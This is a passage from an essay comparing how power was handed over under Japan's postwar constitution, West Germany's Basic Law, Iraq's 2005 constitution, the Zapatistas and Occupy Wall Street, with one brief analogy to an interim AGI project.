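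Law (2013), in *The Myth of the Imposed Constitution*, argues that MacArthur forced the constitution on Japan's leaders but not on the Japanese people. Polls from before and after its adoption showed public support for a symbolic emperor, a stronger Diet, better protection of rights and the reform or abolition of the House of Peers. All of these were in the American draft, and none were in Matsumoto's. On this view, MacArthur used his control of the agenda to get a popular document past an unpopular elite. Lummis (2018), in *We, the Japanese People*, describes what happened more bluntly, as a seizure of power by a short-lived alliance between the occupiers and part of the Japanese people.

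Law's evidence considerably weakens the conservative critique, because the polls were a better guide to what the public wanted than the views of the politicians MacArthur overruled. Rejecting the American draft also would not have left Japan with a constitution its people had chosen. The Japan Times' *Playing with fire is dangerous* (2014) points out that a few oligarchs had imposed the Meiji Constitution and presented it as a gift from the emperor.

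On Simmons's view of consent, however, wanting what a constitution contains is different from authorising somebody to enact it. Whether the Japanese later consented depends on what they have done with the constitution since 1952.

### Is eighty years of silence consent?

The Japanese have elected and removed governments under the constitution and gone to court over it. In 1973, a court in Sapporo ruled that the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's armed forces, were unconstitutional, though a higher court overturned the decision. People have also demonstrated in the constitution's defense. About 14,000 gathered outside the Diet to oppose revision on 3 November 2026, the eightieth anniversary of its promulgation, according to *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP),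 the conservative party that has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955, wants to revise the constitution but tries to do so through Article 96, the constitution's own amendment procedure, so in that sense even its critics accept its authority.

The lack of amendments is much weaker evidence. A proposal needs two thirds of each house, so 83 of the 248 members of the upper house can stop it, however many voters want it. Japan had no law on how to hold the required referendum until 2007. Jiji Press' *Majority Hope Constitutional Revision Debate to Advance* (2026) notes that the Diet has never sent voters a proposal. Tsuneo Kitamura, an LDP member of the upper house, told one of its committees in November 2026 that it was "extremely abnormal" that nobody had yet consulted the people.

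The Americans helped set this bar for amending the constitution. The Constitution Investigation Association's outline would have allowed amendment by a simple majority in both houses and required a new constitution within ten years. Rowell listed the ten-year rule among the outline's outstanding liberal provisions, but he thought amendment was too easy and recommended a referendum. The final text includes the referendum but not the ten-year rule. If the rule had survived, the Japanese would have had to adopt their own constitution by about 1957, after the occupation had ended, and there would be much less dispute about its legitimacy now.

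Law answers that a bar to amendment is too high only if it stops the people from getting what they want. Writing in the mid-2010s, he saw no reliable sign that most Japanese wanted an amendment, and put support for revising Article 9 at between a quarter and a third. Recent polls on revision in general make the first claim hard to maintain. In a postal survey by the *Yomiuri Shimbun* newspaper in March and April 2025, 60 percent called revision desirable and 36 percent wanted to keep the constitution as it was, according to Asia Business Daily. Jiji Press' *Half in Japan Supports Constitutional Revision* (2026) reports that in a monthly poll in May 2026, 50.3 percent said revision was necessary and 25.6 percent said it was not. A separate face-to-face survey that month found 53.2 percent in favour, according to Jiji Press' *Majority in Japan Backs Constitutional Amendments* (2026).

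Fewer people support specific changes than support revision in general. Of those who thought revision necessary in the monthly poll, 48 percent gave priority to recognising the Self-Defense Forces in Article 9. That is about 24 percent of all respondents, though others might vote for such an amendment without putting it first. The *Yomiuri* survey found more opposition to changing Article 9 than support for it. Opinion also changes with events. A 2016 Council on Foreign Relations review of polls found that support for revision had been higher in the 2000s and had fallen after Shinzo Abe's cabinet reinterpreted Article 9.

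That reinterpretation further complicates the argument from silence. Law observes that the text has stayed fixed partly because governments have changed its meaning, or left parts of it unenforced, without amending it under Article 96. Japan, for example, has a substantial military even though the constitution forbids "war potential". Even if voters have consented to something by leaving the constitution alone, it is unclear whether they consented to the words of 1946 or to later cabinets' interpretations of them.

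A direct answer may come soon. The LDP alone won two thirds of the lower house in February 2026, though Sakaiya (2026), in *Rethinking Japan’s Constitution for a New Era*, cautions that support for the party is not support for revision. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants a proposal in sight by the party's convention in February 2027. But her coalition lacks a majority in the upper house, and its two parties disagree about Article 9. The LDP would keep the article's wording and add a mention of the Self-Defense Forces, while its partner would delete the ban on military forces, according to Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026). The parties have made more progress on an emergency clause, which could let legislators stay past their terms after a disaster or an attack. Taiwan's experience is a reason to put a firm time limit in such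 a clause.

A referendum on amending the constitution would be better evidence of consent than anything since 1946, even if voters rejected the amendment, because they would finally have had the power to decide. Until then, the constitution's origin matters less than it did under MacArthur, because the Japanese can revisit his choices, though with difficulty, and they elect the legislators who can block a change.

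### Advantages few occupied countries have

Japan had a parliamentary tradition to return to. The Diet had met since 1890 and nearly all adult men had been able to vote since the 1920s, though the military had come to dominate politics before the war. The state also survived the surrender. When GHQ demanded a final text overnight, Tatsuo Sato, a senior official of the Bureau of Legislation, could work on one with GHQ's staff. He later helped the Diet's members word their amendments. If the occupiers had dissolved the ministries, they would have had to rebuild them before they could hand anything over.

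The war had also discredited the leaders who opposed reform, so the occupier and much of the public wanted similar things. If they had disagreed about popular sovereignty, MacArthur would have had to choose between his principles and the free will of the people, both of which he claimed to serve.

Most importantly, the United States did not need to govern Japan. It gave up authority over another country, but it kept its bases there, gained an ally, and its own government remained as powerful as before. A ruling party or a company that hands over control of its own institution has no separate source of power to fall back on.

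## West Germany and Iraq: two constitutions written under occupation

In West Germany and Iraq, the occupying powers let local politicians write the constitution but tried to steer them, whereas in Japan American officers wrote the draft themselves. Iraqis elected the assembly that produced their constitution in 2005, and nearly 79 percent of voters approved it in a referendum. West Germans neither elected their drafters nor voted on the text. Yet Iraq was in a civil war within months of its referendum, while West Germany's 1949 constitution is still in force and now applies to all of Germany.

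### A constitution by another name

After the war the United States, Britain and France occupied western Germany, and the Soviet Union occupied the east. Cooperation among the four powers collapsed in the spring of 1948, and in June the Soviets blockaded West Berlin. On 1 July the three western military governors gave the minister-presidents, who headed the western state governments, the papers now called the Frankfurt Documents. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Authorization for Convocation of a Constituent Assembly in the Trizone*, the governors wanted a constituent assembly to meet by 1 September, with about one delegate for every 750,000 people. The assembly was to write a democratic, federal constitution that guaranteed individual rights. If the governors found that the text respected these principles, each state would hold a referendum on it.

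The minister-presidents wanted self-government, but they feared that a western constitution would make the division of Germany permanent. Meeting in Koblenz a week later, they proposed to put off a constitution until there was a solution for all of Germany and Germans had regained enough sovereignty. Until then, a "Parliamentary Council" chosen by the state parliaments would write a "basic law" for the western zones (German History in Documents and Images, *The “Koblenz Decisions” of the West German Minister Presidents*). Their plan had no referendum. The Americans and British objected, but the Germans eventually got the names they wanted and ratification by the state parliaments.

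Normative Orders' *Die Frankfurter Dokumente* (2024) explains that the council's main committee rejected a referendum so that the procedure, too, would show that the law was provisional. Its members also feared a public fight over the text. That fear may have been excessive, since about 95 percent of respondents in a survey that summer preferred a free, democratic West Germany to communist rule. But the survey was for a newspaper published under American auspices, and people could prefer democracy to communism without approving of a particular constitution.

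The Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats each held 27 of the council's 65 voting seats, so neither could write the law alone. The council also had a complete draft with a commentary to work from, which a committee of about 35 delegates had produced in Bavaria in August, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

The Allies intervened several times. In November 1948 their liaison officers gave the council a list of detailed principles. The following March the governors proposed changes to parts of the draft, though they were prepared to overlook some departures from their principles, as *Amendments to the Basic Law Proposed by the Three Military Governors* shows. The worst quarrel was over how much power the federal government should have over the states.

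The council adopted the Basic Law on 8 May 1949 by 53 votes to 12. Four days later the governors approved it with reservations, set out in the *Letter from the Military Governors to Dr. Konrad Adenauer* (German History in Documents and Images). The federal government could not use certain emergency police powers until the Allies agreed. Berlin could send representatives to the new parliament, but they could not vote. Most state boundaries could not change until a peace treaty.

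More than two thirds of the state parliaments then ratified the Basic Law, which was enough to bring it into force. Bavaria's parliament voted against it, mainly because it wanted stronger states. But as Goethe University Frankfurt's *The Frankfurt Documents* notes, the parliament also passed a resolution accepting that the law was valid in Bavaria too.

### What the Allies kept, and how they gave it back

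West Germany elected its first parliament in August 1949, but its new government was not sovereign. Under the Occupation Statute, reproduced in CVCE's *Text of the Occupation Statute of Germany* (2003), the Allies kept control of disarmament, foreign affairs, foreign trade, reparations and several other fields. Any amendment to the Basic Law needed their express approval, and other laws took effect after 21 days unless they objected. The handover was also revocable, since the Allies could resume full authority if they thought it essential to security or to preserving democratic government.

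The Allies set unusually clear terms for German self-government, however. At Koblenz the minister-presidents had asked them to define their powers in a written statute, with any doubtful case going to the Germans. They got a published list of those powers, though not everything they had asked for. The Allies also had to review the statute within 18 months, with a view to extending German authority. They did so in March 1951, letting West Germany set up its own foreign ministry and giving up most of their power over its laws. The statute ended in May 1955, as West Germany joined NATO. Only the Allies' rights over Berlin and over Germany as a whole lasted until the settlement of 1990.

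The review clause was probably not the only reason the Allies kept to this course. After war broke out in Korea in June 1950, they wanted German soldiers to help defend Western Europe, so Konrad Adenauer, the first chancellor, could ask for sovereignty in return. This supports the pressure version of the claim, though the pressure came from the Allies' need for German help, never from a German threat to resist them.

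### The clause Germany never used

Under Article 146, the Basic Law would cease to apply on the day a constitution freely adopted by the German people came into force. Article 23 provided another route to unity by allowing other parts of Germany to join the existing state and its Basic Law. The Saarland, which France had separated from the rest of the country, joined this way in 1957.

An alliance that had campaigned for rapid unification under Article 23 won East Germany's first free election in March 1990. That August the new parliament voted 294 to 62 to join West Germany, and the two states united on 3 October without writing a new constitution. Some dissidents who had led the 1989 protests had wanted one, followed by a referendum in both states, and had helped prepare a draft for East Germany. They complained that about 16 million people were entering a state whose rules they had played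 no part in making. Supporters of Article 23 answered that East Germany's economy was failing, its people were leaving for the West and Soviet consent might not last. They could also point to the election result. The negotiators reworded Article 146 but kept it, so the German people may still replace the Basic Law.

Support for West Germany's institutions grew even though the public had never voted on the constitution, the Basic Law. For *The Civic Culture* (1963), Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba asked people in five countries what they were most proud of about their country. Only 7 percent of West Germans mentioned their political institutions, compared with 46 percent of the British and 85 percent of Americans. By 1978 the West German figure had risen to 31 percent, according to the political scientist David Conradt. People could accept the Basic Law while being proud of other things, so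 the early figure doesn't show that the other 93 percent rejected it. The increase may also reflect gratitude for prosperity as well as approval of the constitution. But it came after two decades in which West Germans had voted, gone to court and changed their government under the Basic Law, so their acceptance probably owed more to how it worked in practice than to how it was adopted.

### Iraq's interim law

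The United States and its allies overthrew Saddam Hussein in April 2003 and governed Iraq through a Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA). The CPA first planned to have a committee of its own appointees draft a constitution, then proposed a complicated system of caucuses whose members it would also have appointed, at least indirectly. Morrow explains in *Deconstituting Mesopotamia* that American officials feared elected drafters would be Islamist and friendly to Iran. Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, the most influential cleric among Iraq's Shia majority, ruled that only elected representatives could write the constitution. Although Sistani had no soldiers to oppose the CPA's, the CPA could not govern against most of the population, and it gave up both plans.

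In March 2004 the CPA issued an interim constitution that Iraqi politicians had negotiated largely in secret with American officials. Article 61 required an elected National Assembly to finish a draft of the permanent constitution by 15 August 2005 and hold a referendum by 15 October. The draft would fail if a majority of voters rejected it, or if two thirds of the voters did so in any three of the 18 provinces. The Kurds had insisted on this provincial veto at the last minute to protect their three northern provinces. The assembly could claim a single six-month extension, but it had to ask by 1 August. If it neither finished nor asked in time, it would have to dissolve and face new elections.

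These rules had considerable strengths. They gave the public a say at the beginning and end of the process, required the assembly to seek proposals from citizens, and let a regional minority block a text it could not accept. In June 2004 the CPA dissolved itself and transferred formal sovereignty to an Iraqi government, but foreign troops stayed.

Sunni Arabs, roughly a fifth of the population, had dominated Iraq under Saddam. In November 2004 their main organisations announced a boycott of the election on 30 January 2005 because the country was under occupation. Insurgents also threatened Sunnis who meant to vote. Turnout in Anbar province was about 2 percent. Sunni Arabs won only 17 of the 275 seats, while the main Shia alliance won 140 and the Kurdish list 75. But several Sunni leaders had indicated they would still help write the constitution, and Shia and Kurdish politicians promised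 to include them.

### One month at the table

The promise took five months to carry out. The assembly formed a drafting committee of 55 on 10 May and agreed in June to add 15 Sunni Arabs, who attended their first meeting on 8 July. They had no vote because nobody had elected them, so the committee was to decide by consensus. On 19 July gunmen killed one of the new members, and others stayed away until 25 July.

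Jonathan Morrow was in Baghdad that summer, advising the drafters for the US Institute of Peace, which Congress had set up. Morrow (2005) reports in *Iraq's Constitutional Process II* that the committee's chairman, Humam Hamoudi, wanted to continue until 15 September, and that senior Kurdish and Shia negotiators agreed. The American ambassador, Zalmay Khalilzad, called the party leaders together and pressed them to keep to 15 August. Morrow considers this the main reason the assembly never asked for its extension. American planners had come to see a finished constitution as both a sign of success and a way to leave Iraq.

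On 8 August Shia and Kurdish party leaders took over the negotiations and began meeting privately in a group that committee members called "the kitchen". Sunni negotiators often asked to attend but were rarely invited. Four days later the American embassy circulated its own English version of the draft, with tracked changes. One professor in Baghdad half-joked that Iraqis feared a constitution written in Washington and "dropped from a helicopter onto Baghdad".

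Even so, the leaders missed the deadline. The interim law required the assembly to dissolve if that happened, and an election would probably have brought in more Sunni Arabs. Instead, the assembly gave itself another week, apparently by amending the law, and its leaders then announced further delays with no clear legal basis. The draft reached the assembly on 28 August, 13 days late. The Americans had discouraged a lawful extension, but the leaders took extra time anyway, without the committee on which the Sunnis had been sitting.

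Public consultation was no more successful. Iraqis responded in large numbers, at some risk, but their answers did not affect the text. An outreach office had collected 126,000 questionnaires by 10 August, none of them from Kurdish or Sunni Arab areas. The total later passed 400,000, but by Morrow's account none of the questionnaires reached the committee before it stopped work.

Hamoudi had asked consultants at Morrow's institute how to extend the deadline, so Morrow was not an entirely detached judge of whether more time would have helped. He concedes that the two sides may have been too far apart. The Kurds and the largest Shia party wanted strong regions, while Sunni Arabs feared being left with little oil between a Kurdish region in the north and a Shia one in the south. Some Shia and Kurdish negotiators suspected that the Sunnis wanted the talks to fail to bring about new elections.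 Morrow's best evidence that more time would have helped is that ordinary Shia had also seen federalism as a plan for Kurdish secession a year earlier, and many changed their minds over months of discussion. Some Sunni lawyers were also becoming more open to federalism in July. Perhaps they could have persuaded their own communities by the following February, when a full extension would have run out.

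### A veto that fell one province short

In the referendum of 15 October, more than 94 percent of voters approved the constitution in every mainly Shia province of the south, and about 99 percent did in the three Kurdish provinces. The constitution would have failed if two thirds of voters in each of three provinces had rejected it. In Anbar 97 percent voted no, and in Salahaddin 82 percent did, but in Nineveh, which has a large Sunni Arab population, only 55 percent did. Sunni politicians alleged fraud in Nineveh, but United Nations monitors thought the vote had gone well. Less than two weeks before the referendum, the assembly had tried to make rejection in a province require two thirds of all registered voters, rather than of those who voted, which would have made a veto almost impossible. It backed down after international criticism.

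A late promise to consider amendments may have helped the constitution pass. Just before the vote, Shia and Kurdish leaders added what became Article 142, which required the first parliament to form a committee representing the main groups in Iraqi society. The committee would recommend amendments within four months. In return, the Iraqi Islamic Party, a moderate Sunni group, told its followers to vote yes. PBS (2007) reported that the promise and other last-minute changes won over enough Sunnis to matter.

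The committee first met in November 2006 and delivered its final report in July 2009, more than two years late. The report left the main dispute unsettled, describing the articles that divide power and oil between Baghdad and the regions as "still under discussion". I-CONnect's *Iraq’s Constitutional Review Committee Delivers its Final Report to Parliament* (2009) explains that the committee had removed stronger proposals because the Kurds would have rejected them. The Kurds could do so because Article 142 kept the three-province veto. Sunni Arabs could have used that veto to block a constitution they did not want, but after ratification it made the constitution harder for them to change.

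By 2009 the Shia and Sunni members of the committee agreed on most things, and the Kurds, another minority, stood in the way. The Kurds had suffered mass killings under a strong government in Baghdad and had reason to fear a new one. So the majority had not simply cheated the Sunni Arabs. But whoever was to blame, Sunni Arabs had given up their best chance to block the constitution in exchange for a review that nobody had to complete.

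Parliament had still not amended the constitution by September 2022, when Al-Amin and Wahab (2022) reviewed the process in *Iraq's Constitutional Moment?*. They found that Sunni parties now opposed any weakening of the federal system because they feared permanent Shia control of the central government. Many Sunni politicians were therefore defending the part of the settlement they had most disliked. In October 2026, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News (2026) reported that the head of Iraq's Supreme Judicial Council had called for a review of the constitution, and according to the Iraqi broadcaster Alsumaria, the president of the Federal Supreme Court thought the proposal deserved study.

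### What the votes achieved

Iraq's votes had some value. Sistani's demand for elections took the drafting away from American appointees, and the Shia majority, too, would probably have resisted a text written by those appointees. Morrow thinks the final constitution represented the views of most Iraqis fairly accurately. But a referendum lets people vote only yes or no, and Sunni Arabs used it to reject a bargain between two other groups. The result showed how many people supported that bargain, but it gave those who lost no new reason to accept it.

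Al-Ali (2010), a former United Nations adviser in Iraq, goes further and argues that the constitution had no legitimacy inside the country. His evidence is that the state could not keep order or provide basic services and did not apply many of the constitution's provisions. This is clearer evidence of a failure of government than of a defect in the constitution's origins. The two are hard to separate in Iraq, though, because people who rejected the constitution were also fighting the government that was supposed to apply it.

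Bavaria is the nearest German equivalent to Anbar. Bavarian politicians had helped to write the Basic Law, lost some arguments and voted no, but they still had their own state government and a chance of national office. Sunni Arabs had little of that security, and the comparison suggests that this is what the referendum lacked. Their representatives had spent a month on a committee without a vote, and then the party leaders stopped using the committee. The boycott was partly their own choice, but insurgents made it dangerous to choose differently. East Germans also had no part in West Germany's council. Their exclusion did not threaten the new state because the Soviet Union kept them outside it, and when they could decide for themselves, they chose to join.

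Most other circumstances favoured West Germany too. The Allies had defeated Germany completely, nobody was waging an insurgency against them, and the Berlin blockade made them look more like protectors than conquerors. In Iraq, insurgents were carrying out about 70 attacks a day in August 2005, and the drafters met behind blast walls that few citizens could pass. By 1947 the western German states had elected parliaments that could choose the council and ratify its text. In Iraq, the CPA had dissolved the army and dismissed senior members of Saddam's party within weeks of taking charge. This removed many of the people who had run the state and left thousands of armed men without a salary.

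The Parliamentary Council had a deadline for starting its work but none for finishing, and it took eight months. A fixed date had helped Portugal in 1975 because it stopped those in power from postponing an election they might lose. In Iraq, the powerful were in a hurry, and the deadline hurt the group that was least prepared. This suggests that a fixed date protects the weaker side only when delay would benefit the stronger one.

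Outside control also took different forms. In West Germany the Allies had a written veto, and everyone could read what it covered and when it would be reviewed. Iraq was formally sovereign by the time it wrote its constitution, so the United States had no official veto over the text, but it had troops, money and an ambassador who attended the leaders' meetings. Iraqis had no document setting out how far this influence went and no procedure for reducing it. A holder that means to give up control in stages may gain more credibility by honestly listing the powers it is keeping than by declaring early that it has none.

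None of this shows that a constitution does better without a popular vote. West Germany had so many other advantages that a referendum on the Basic Law might have passed easily, which would have left critics with one less argument against it.

### A promise with nothing behind it

Germany's Article 146 and Iraq's Article 142 both treated the constitution as unfinished, but neither led to a new text. Leaving the German clause unused did little harm because no large group had accepted the Basic Law on condition that it be replaced. The East German dissidents of 1990 came closest, but most East German voters preferred the quicker route to unification. Germans could ignore the clause because they were reasonably content with the constitution they had, as the Japanese were when they let their own review pass in the late 1940s.

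Sunni Arabs were dissatisfied, and some had voted yes because they expected changes. The commitment problem was severe because the promise was to be kept after the referendum, when Sunni Arab votes were no longer needed. If the committee failed to agree, the constitution stayed as it was. The groups that had written it were happy with that outcome, so they lost nothing by delaying.

The promise would have been safer if they too had stood to lose something from failure. For example, the disputed articles could have lapsed after two years unless voters renewed them, though that might have exposed the Kurds to the central government they feared. Someone would also have had to enforce the promise. Iraq's interim law penalized a missed deadline with dissolution and new elections, but the assembly avoided the penalty in August 2005 by changing the date. Forethought's idea of an interim AGI project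 with a binding duty to renegotiate could fail in the same way. The duty has to specify what the project loses if the talks fail, and somebody outside the project must be able to impose that loss.

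## The Zapatistas and Occupy Wall Street: movements that tried to practise the politics they wanted

Iraq's Article 142, like Sun Yat-sen's tutelage, asked people to accept rule by others now in return for a share of power later. Some radicals reject that bargain. They think a movement should organise itself now in the way its members want society to work later, an approach political theorists call prefigurative politics. On this view, even a holder of power who sincerely intends to share it will probably fail, because an organisation run from above never gives people the practice they need to run it themselves.

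Two movements have tested the idea under very different conditions. The Zapatistas, mostly Maya villagers in southern Mexico, have governed themselves for three decades alongside the army that founded their movement. Occupy Wall Street, which camped in a New York park for two months in 2011, had no commanders. The movement with the army has lasted far longer, which the argument would not lead us to expect.

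### Learning by doing

The term "prefigurative" got its current meaning from Boggs (1977), in *Marxism, Prefigurative Communism, and the Problem of Workers' Control*. A movement is prefigurative if its everyday practice already contains the social relations, decision-making and culture it aims for. Boggs traced the tradition from the nineteenth-century anarchists to the workers' councils of Russia, Italy and Germany around the end of the First World War. Its followers feared recreating hierarchy under a new ideology, distrusted centralised parties and unions, and put their hopes in small local bodies. Wini Breines, who studied the American New Left of the 1960s, contrasted prefigurative politics with strategic politics, which means building an organisation that can win power. She thought the New Left avoided building one deliberately, to escape the oligarchy that Michels had predicted, though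 many people put it down to incompetence.

The argument is that people learn to govern themselves by doing it, as they learn to swim by swimming, and that hierarchical organisations teach leaders to decide and everyone else to wait for instructions. Paul Raekstad and Sofa Saio Gradin, in *Prefigurative Politics* (2020), add that people who run their own affairs also come to want to, and to believe that it is possible. If this is right, a handover needs more than a fixed date and a strong opposition, because the people who receive power may not know how to use it. Goldman had drawn a similar lesson from Russia.

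The anthropologist Marianne Maeckelbergh, who took part in the protests against global summits in the 2000s, defends prefiguration as a strategy in its own right. She argues that a movement whose members want different things cannot agree on a blueprint beforehand, but can try out ways of deciding together.

Boggs thought that such movements had mostly failed. In 1920, 600,000 Italian workers occupied more than 200 factories, but the factory councils hardly spread beyond Piedmont, and even in Turin each factory organised its own defence. The government, some industrialists and the unions ended the occupations with a vague agreement on "union control", which fascism soon made worthless. In Russia the Bolsheviks absorbed the councils, and in Germany many councils came to serve skilled workers who wanted a say in management. Boggs concluded that local bodies cannot survive long beside a hostile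 state unless they quickly form a wider authority. Their distrust of central organisation made this harder.

### An army that set up civilian governments

In November 1983 a few guerrillas, several of them from Mexican cities, made camp in the Lacandon jungle in the state of Chiapas. They called themselves the Zapatista Army of National Liberation (EZLN) and spent ten years recruiting secretly in the villages. On 1 January 1994 they seized several towns. Large demonstrations elsewhere in Mexico helped bring about a ceasefire after twelve days of fighting. The government signed an agreement on indigenous rights in 1996, but in 2001 Congress passed a law that the Zapatistas believed betrayed it. They decided to carry out the agreement themselves.

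Zapatista villages had been forming autonomous municipalities since December 1994. These were supposed to be civilian, but an EZLN speaker in El Kilombo Intergalactico's *Beyond Resistance Everything* recalled that the military structure was still carrying out government functions. The EZLN's leaders wrote in their 2005 *Sixth Declaration of the Selva Lacandona* that the political-military part of the movement "is not democratic, because it is an army". It had been making decisions that belonged to elected civilians, and the habit was hard to break after many years of preparing for war and fighting one.

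In August 2003 the Zapatistas created five Councils of Good Government, and later expanded them to twelve. Village assemblies chose their own authorities, several villages formed a municipality, and each council brought together delegates from the municipalities of its zone. The councils coordinated schools and clinics, settled disputes, dealt with outsiders and directed donations where they were most needed. Control over donations mattered a great deal, because visitors had previously given money wherever they liked and some villages had received far more than others. The EZLN also handed over the aid and contacts it had built up abroad, and declared that its leaders no longer gave orders in civil matters.

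Delegates were unpaid and served in shifts, which in some zones lasted only a week or two. Subcomandante Marcos, then the movement's spokesman, admitted in 2004 that a visitor who had arranged something with one team might have to start again with the next. But he thought the councils taught people how to govern, and that rotation made corruption harder. Rotation was also an answer to Michels, since it stopped a few experienced officials from becoming indispensable.

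Some evidence suggests that people did learn. Subcomandante Moisés, who later replaced Marcos as spokesman, recalled in Enlace Zapatista's *Tenth Part* (2023) that villagers with a complaint once had to go to the army's command to have somebody write it down. Later every autonomous authority had someone who could write. The movement trained its own health workers, and its schools taught Spanish to young people whose parents could barely talk to one another because they spoke different Maya languages.

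### How much the army let go

The political scientist Neil Harvey, who has done fieldwork in Chiapas, thinks the transfer was substantial. In *Zapatistalar 30 yıl sonra nerede?*, an interview with Bagok (2026), he describes a shift from highly centralised military command to stronger civilian leadership in hundreds of communities. The historian Jérôme Baschet, who sympathises with the movement, is more cautious. In *The Reorganization of Zapatista Autonomy*, he calls the transfer partial and suggests that the army's hierarchy may have both been decisive in keeping self-government alive and made it more fragile. The sociologist Marco Estrada Saavedra, who studied Tojolabal Maya villages in the region, was more critical. In his account, the army's structure came to dominate the villages' own, and many families left the movement.

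The position of women complicates the prefigurative argument. Marcos reported in 2004 that women held at least a third of the places on the army's clandestine committees, but on average less than 1 percent of the posts in the councils and municipalities. The army had adopted a law on women's rights before the uprising, but village assemblies mostly kept choosing men. A hierarchy can sometimes impose equality that participants would not choose, at least at first.

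In November 2023 Moisés announced that the councils and municipalities no longer existed. He said they had become a pyramid. Proposals from the authorities changed on their way down to the villages, opinions from the villages did not reach the authorities, and some officials had begun to decide things by themselves. New people took office every three years, but nobody had properly trained the village authorities meant to succeed them. Some officials had mismanaged funds and been punished. Schools for Chiapas' *EZLN Critiques Flaws in Functioning of Autonomous Government* reports Marcos's version, in which young Zapatistas concluded that their own government was copying the system they opposed.

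One of Moisés's complaints was that the councils had not fully passed on the guidelines and suggestions of the CCRI, the committee that leads the EZLN. So twenty years after the army's leaders had supposedly withdrawn from civil matters, they were still advising the councils, and they saw the failure to pass on their advice as a fault in the system. Even if they were only advising, it is difficult to ignore advice from people who command an army.

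The new arrangement, which Moisés sets out in Enlace Zapatista's *Ninth Part* (2023), puts a Local Autonomous Government in every Zapatista community. It answers to the community's assembly and controls its own schools, clinics and money. There are now thousands of these governments, where there were once a few dozen municipalities. They can form regional collectives, which can call assemblies for a whole zone, but those assemblies have no authority of their own. At the same time the army reorganised itself to defend the villages and help them survive if they were cut off from one another. As Baschet points out, the regions had previously existed only as a level of the army's structure, so the new civilian regions follow the military ones.

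Organised crime had made Chiapas much more dangerous by then, and Baschet cannot tell whether this or the councils' failings mattered more. He also thinks it naive to suppose the EZLN is as strong as it was in 1994 or 2003. Decentralisation may therefore have been partly a retreat.

It is also unclear who decided. Moisés said that the change took ten years of thought, including three spent preparing to put it into practice, and that assemblies in each area had discussed it until they agreed. His account may well be true, but the public heard it from an army officer, and no independent civilian body existed that could have contradicted him. The EZLN has never laid down its arms (Verdugo and Verza, 2026, *Zapatistas begin a 'Tour for Life' from Chiapas to Mexico City*), so it could presumably take back the power it has given. Doing so would risk a great deal, because a guerrilla army needs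 its villages for food, recruits and silence, and villagers who are worn out or unhappy can leave the movement. Under the pressure version of the claim, we would expect a holder of power in that position to share it.

### After the reorganisation

The new assembly of collectives now issues statements in its own name. In October 2026, in Enlace Zapatista's *Asamblea de Colectivos de Gobiernos Autónomos Zapatistas* (2026), it protested about events in La Culebra, a village where Zapatistas live beside supporters of the governing party. According to the assembly, village officials had jailed and fined Zapatista parents for keeping their children out of the state school, then fined people who reported it. The fines came to 48,450 pesos. The assembly blamed a government programme that gives more money to schools with more pupils. It also complained that the village used local custom to make Zapatistas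 pay for services they did not use, regardless of their individual rights.

This is only the Zapatistas' account, but if it is accurate, a self-governing village was using its powers against a minority. The Zapatistas, who have long demanded respect for indigenous self-government, needed protection from it in this case.

As one remedy, the Zapatistas have offered since 2023 to treat some of the land they seized in 1994 as common, and to lend it in turn to Zapatistas and non-Zapatistas who agree on rules for using it. Baschet suspects the offer is partly meant to reduce attacks by neighbours, since the Zapatistas never had legal title to the land.

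A human rights centre in Chiapas reported several more attacks in late November 2026. *EZLN's Freedom to Demonstrate Is Guaranteed, Sheinbaum Says* (Rojas Gómez, 2026) reports that President Claudia Sheinbaum denied any repression or threat. That week, Moisés led 1,551 Zapatista delegates to Mexico City to meet relatives of people who have disappeared.

### Jo Freeman and the hidden elite

A movement without an army or officials can still have rulers. Freeman (1972) made this argument in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* about the American women's liberation movement, in which she was an organiser. Many of its groups had rejected formal structure because they associated it with domination. Freeman replied that every group has some structure. Friends within a group talk between meetings, listen to one another more attentively and agree on things before other members have heard of them. If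 the group has no other way to make decisions, these friends will run it, whether they mean to or not.

Freeman called such a circle an elite because it had power over the rest of the group without having to answer to them. Getting in might depend on a woman's age, education or marriage, or on having enough free evenings, which put women with full-time jobs at a disadvantage. The other members could not remove the elite because they had never appointed it, and they often could not criticise it because officially it did not exist.

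She accepted that an unstructured group could work if it was small, had one narrow task, kept everybody informed and did not depend on any one person's skills. She thought larger groups needed to assign jobs to specific people democratically, and make those people answerable to the members who chose them. Larger groups also needed to share information and equipment, and to rotate jobs slowly enough for people to learn them. The Zapatistas' early councils had trouble with this because their shifts were short.

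Cathy Levine replied in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (Black Rose, 1974) that small groups were a deliberate strategy. She argued that large organisations turn members into cogs, and that their meetings reward people who are aggressive and articulate. Members of a small group who trust each other can notice such behaviour and learn to deal with it. She also argued that formal structure would not get rid of elites.

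Levine was right on the last point, but Freeman had already conceded that formal rules seldom destroyed informal power. Freeman valued the rules because they gave outsiders a way to challenge that power. Levine's alternative also depends on people knowing one another well, and she did not explain how hundreds of small groups of friends would make decisions that affected all of them.

### Occupy Wall Street

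On 17 September 2011 protesters against economic inequality and the power of banks occupied Zuccotti Park, near Wall Street. The camp used many of the procedures that activists had developed over decades to keep a few people from dominating, so it was not structureless in Freeman's sense. Its general assembly met most evenings. The facilitators changed from one meeting to the next and often moved people from marginalised groups up the list of speakers. The police did not allow amplifiers, so the crowd repeated each speaker's words aloud, phrase by phrase, until everyone had heard them.

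Anyone who turned up at Occupy Wall Street's general assembly could take part in a decision, including people who had arrived that afternoon. The assembly sought consensus by discussing and amending a proposal until nobody objected strongly enough to block it. If someone still blocked it, the proposal could pass with nine tenths of the vote. In a meeting of 300, 31 people could defeat a proposal the other 269 supported.

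The anthropologist David Graeber, who helped plan the occupation, defended consensus in *The Democracy Project* (2013). He argued that a group that cannot force anyone to obey needs decisions that people will carry out willingly, so it makes sense to take strong objections seriously. This is a good argument for people who share an aim and expect to keep working together, but it is weaker for a public meeting where strangers come and go, and where the people who block a decision may have no part in the work that depends on it.

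The assembly soon had a great deal to decide. It received more than half a million dollars in donations and had to approve all but small expenses, while also discussing the movement's political positions. Neighbours complained about the drumming. The camp could ask the drummers to limit it but could not stop them.

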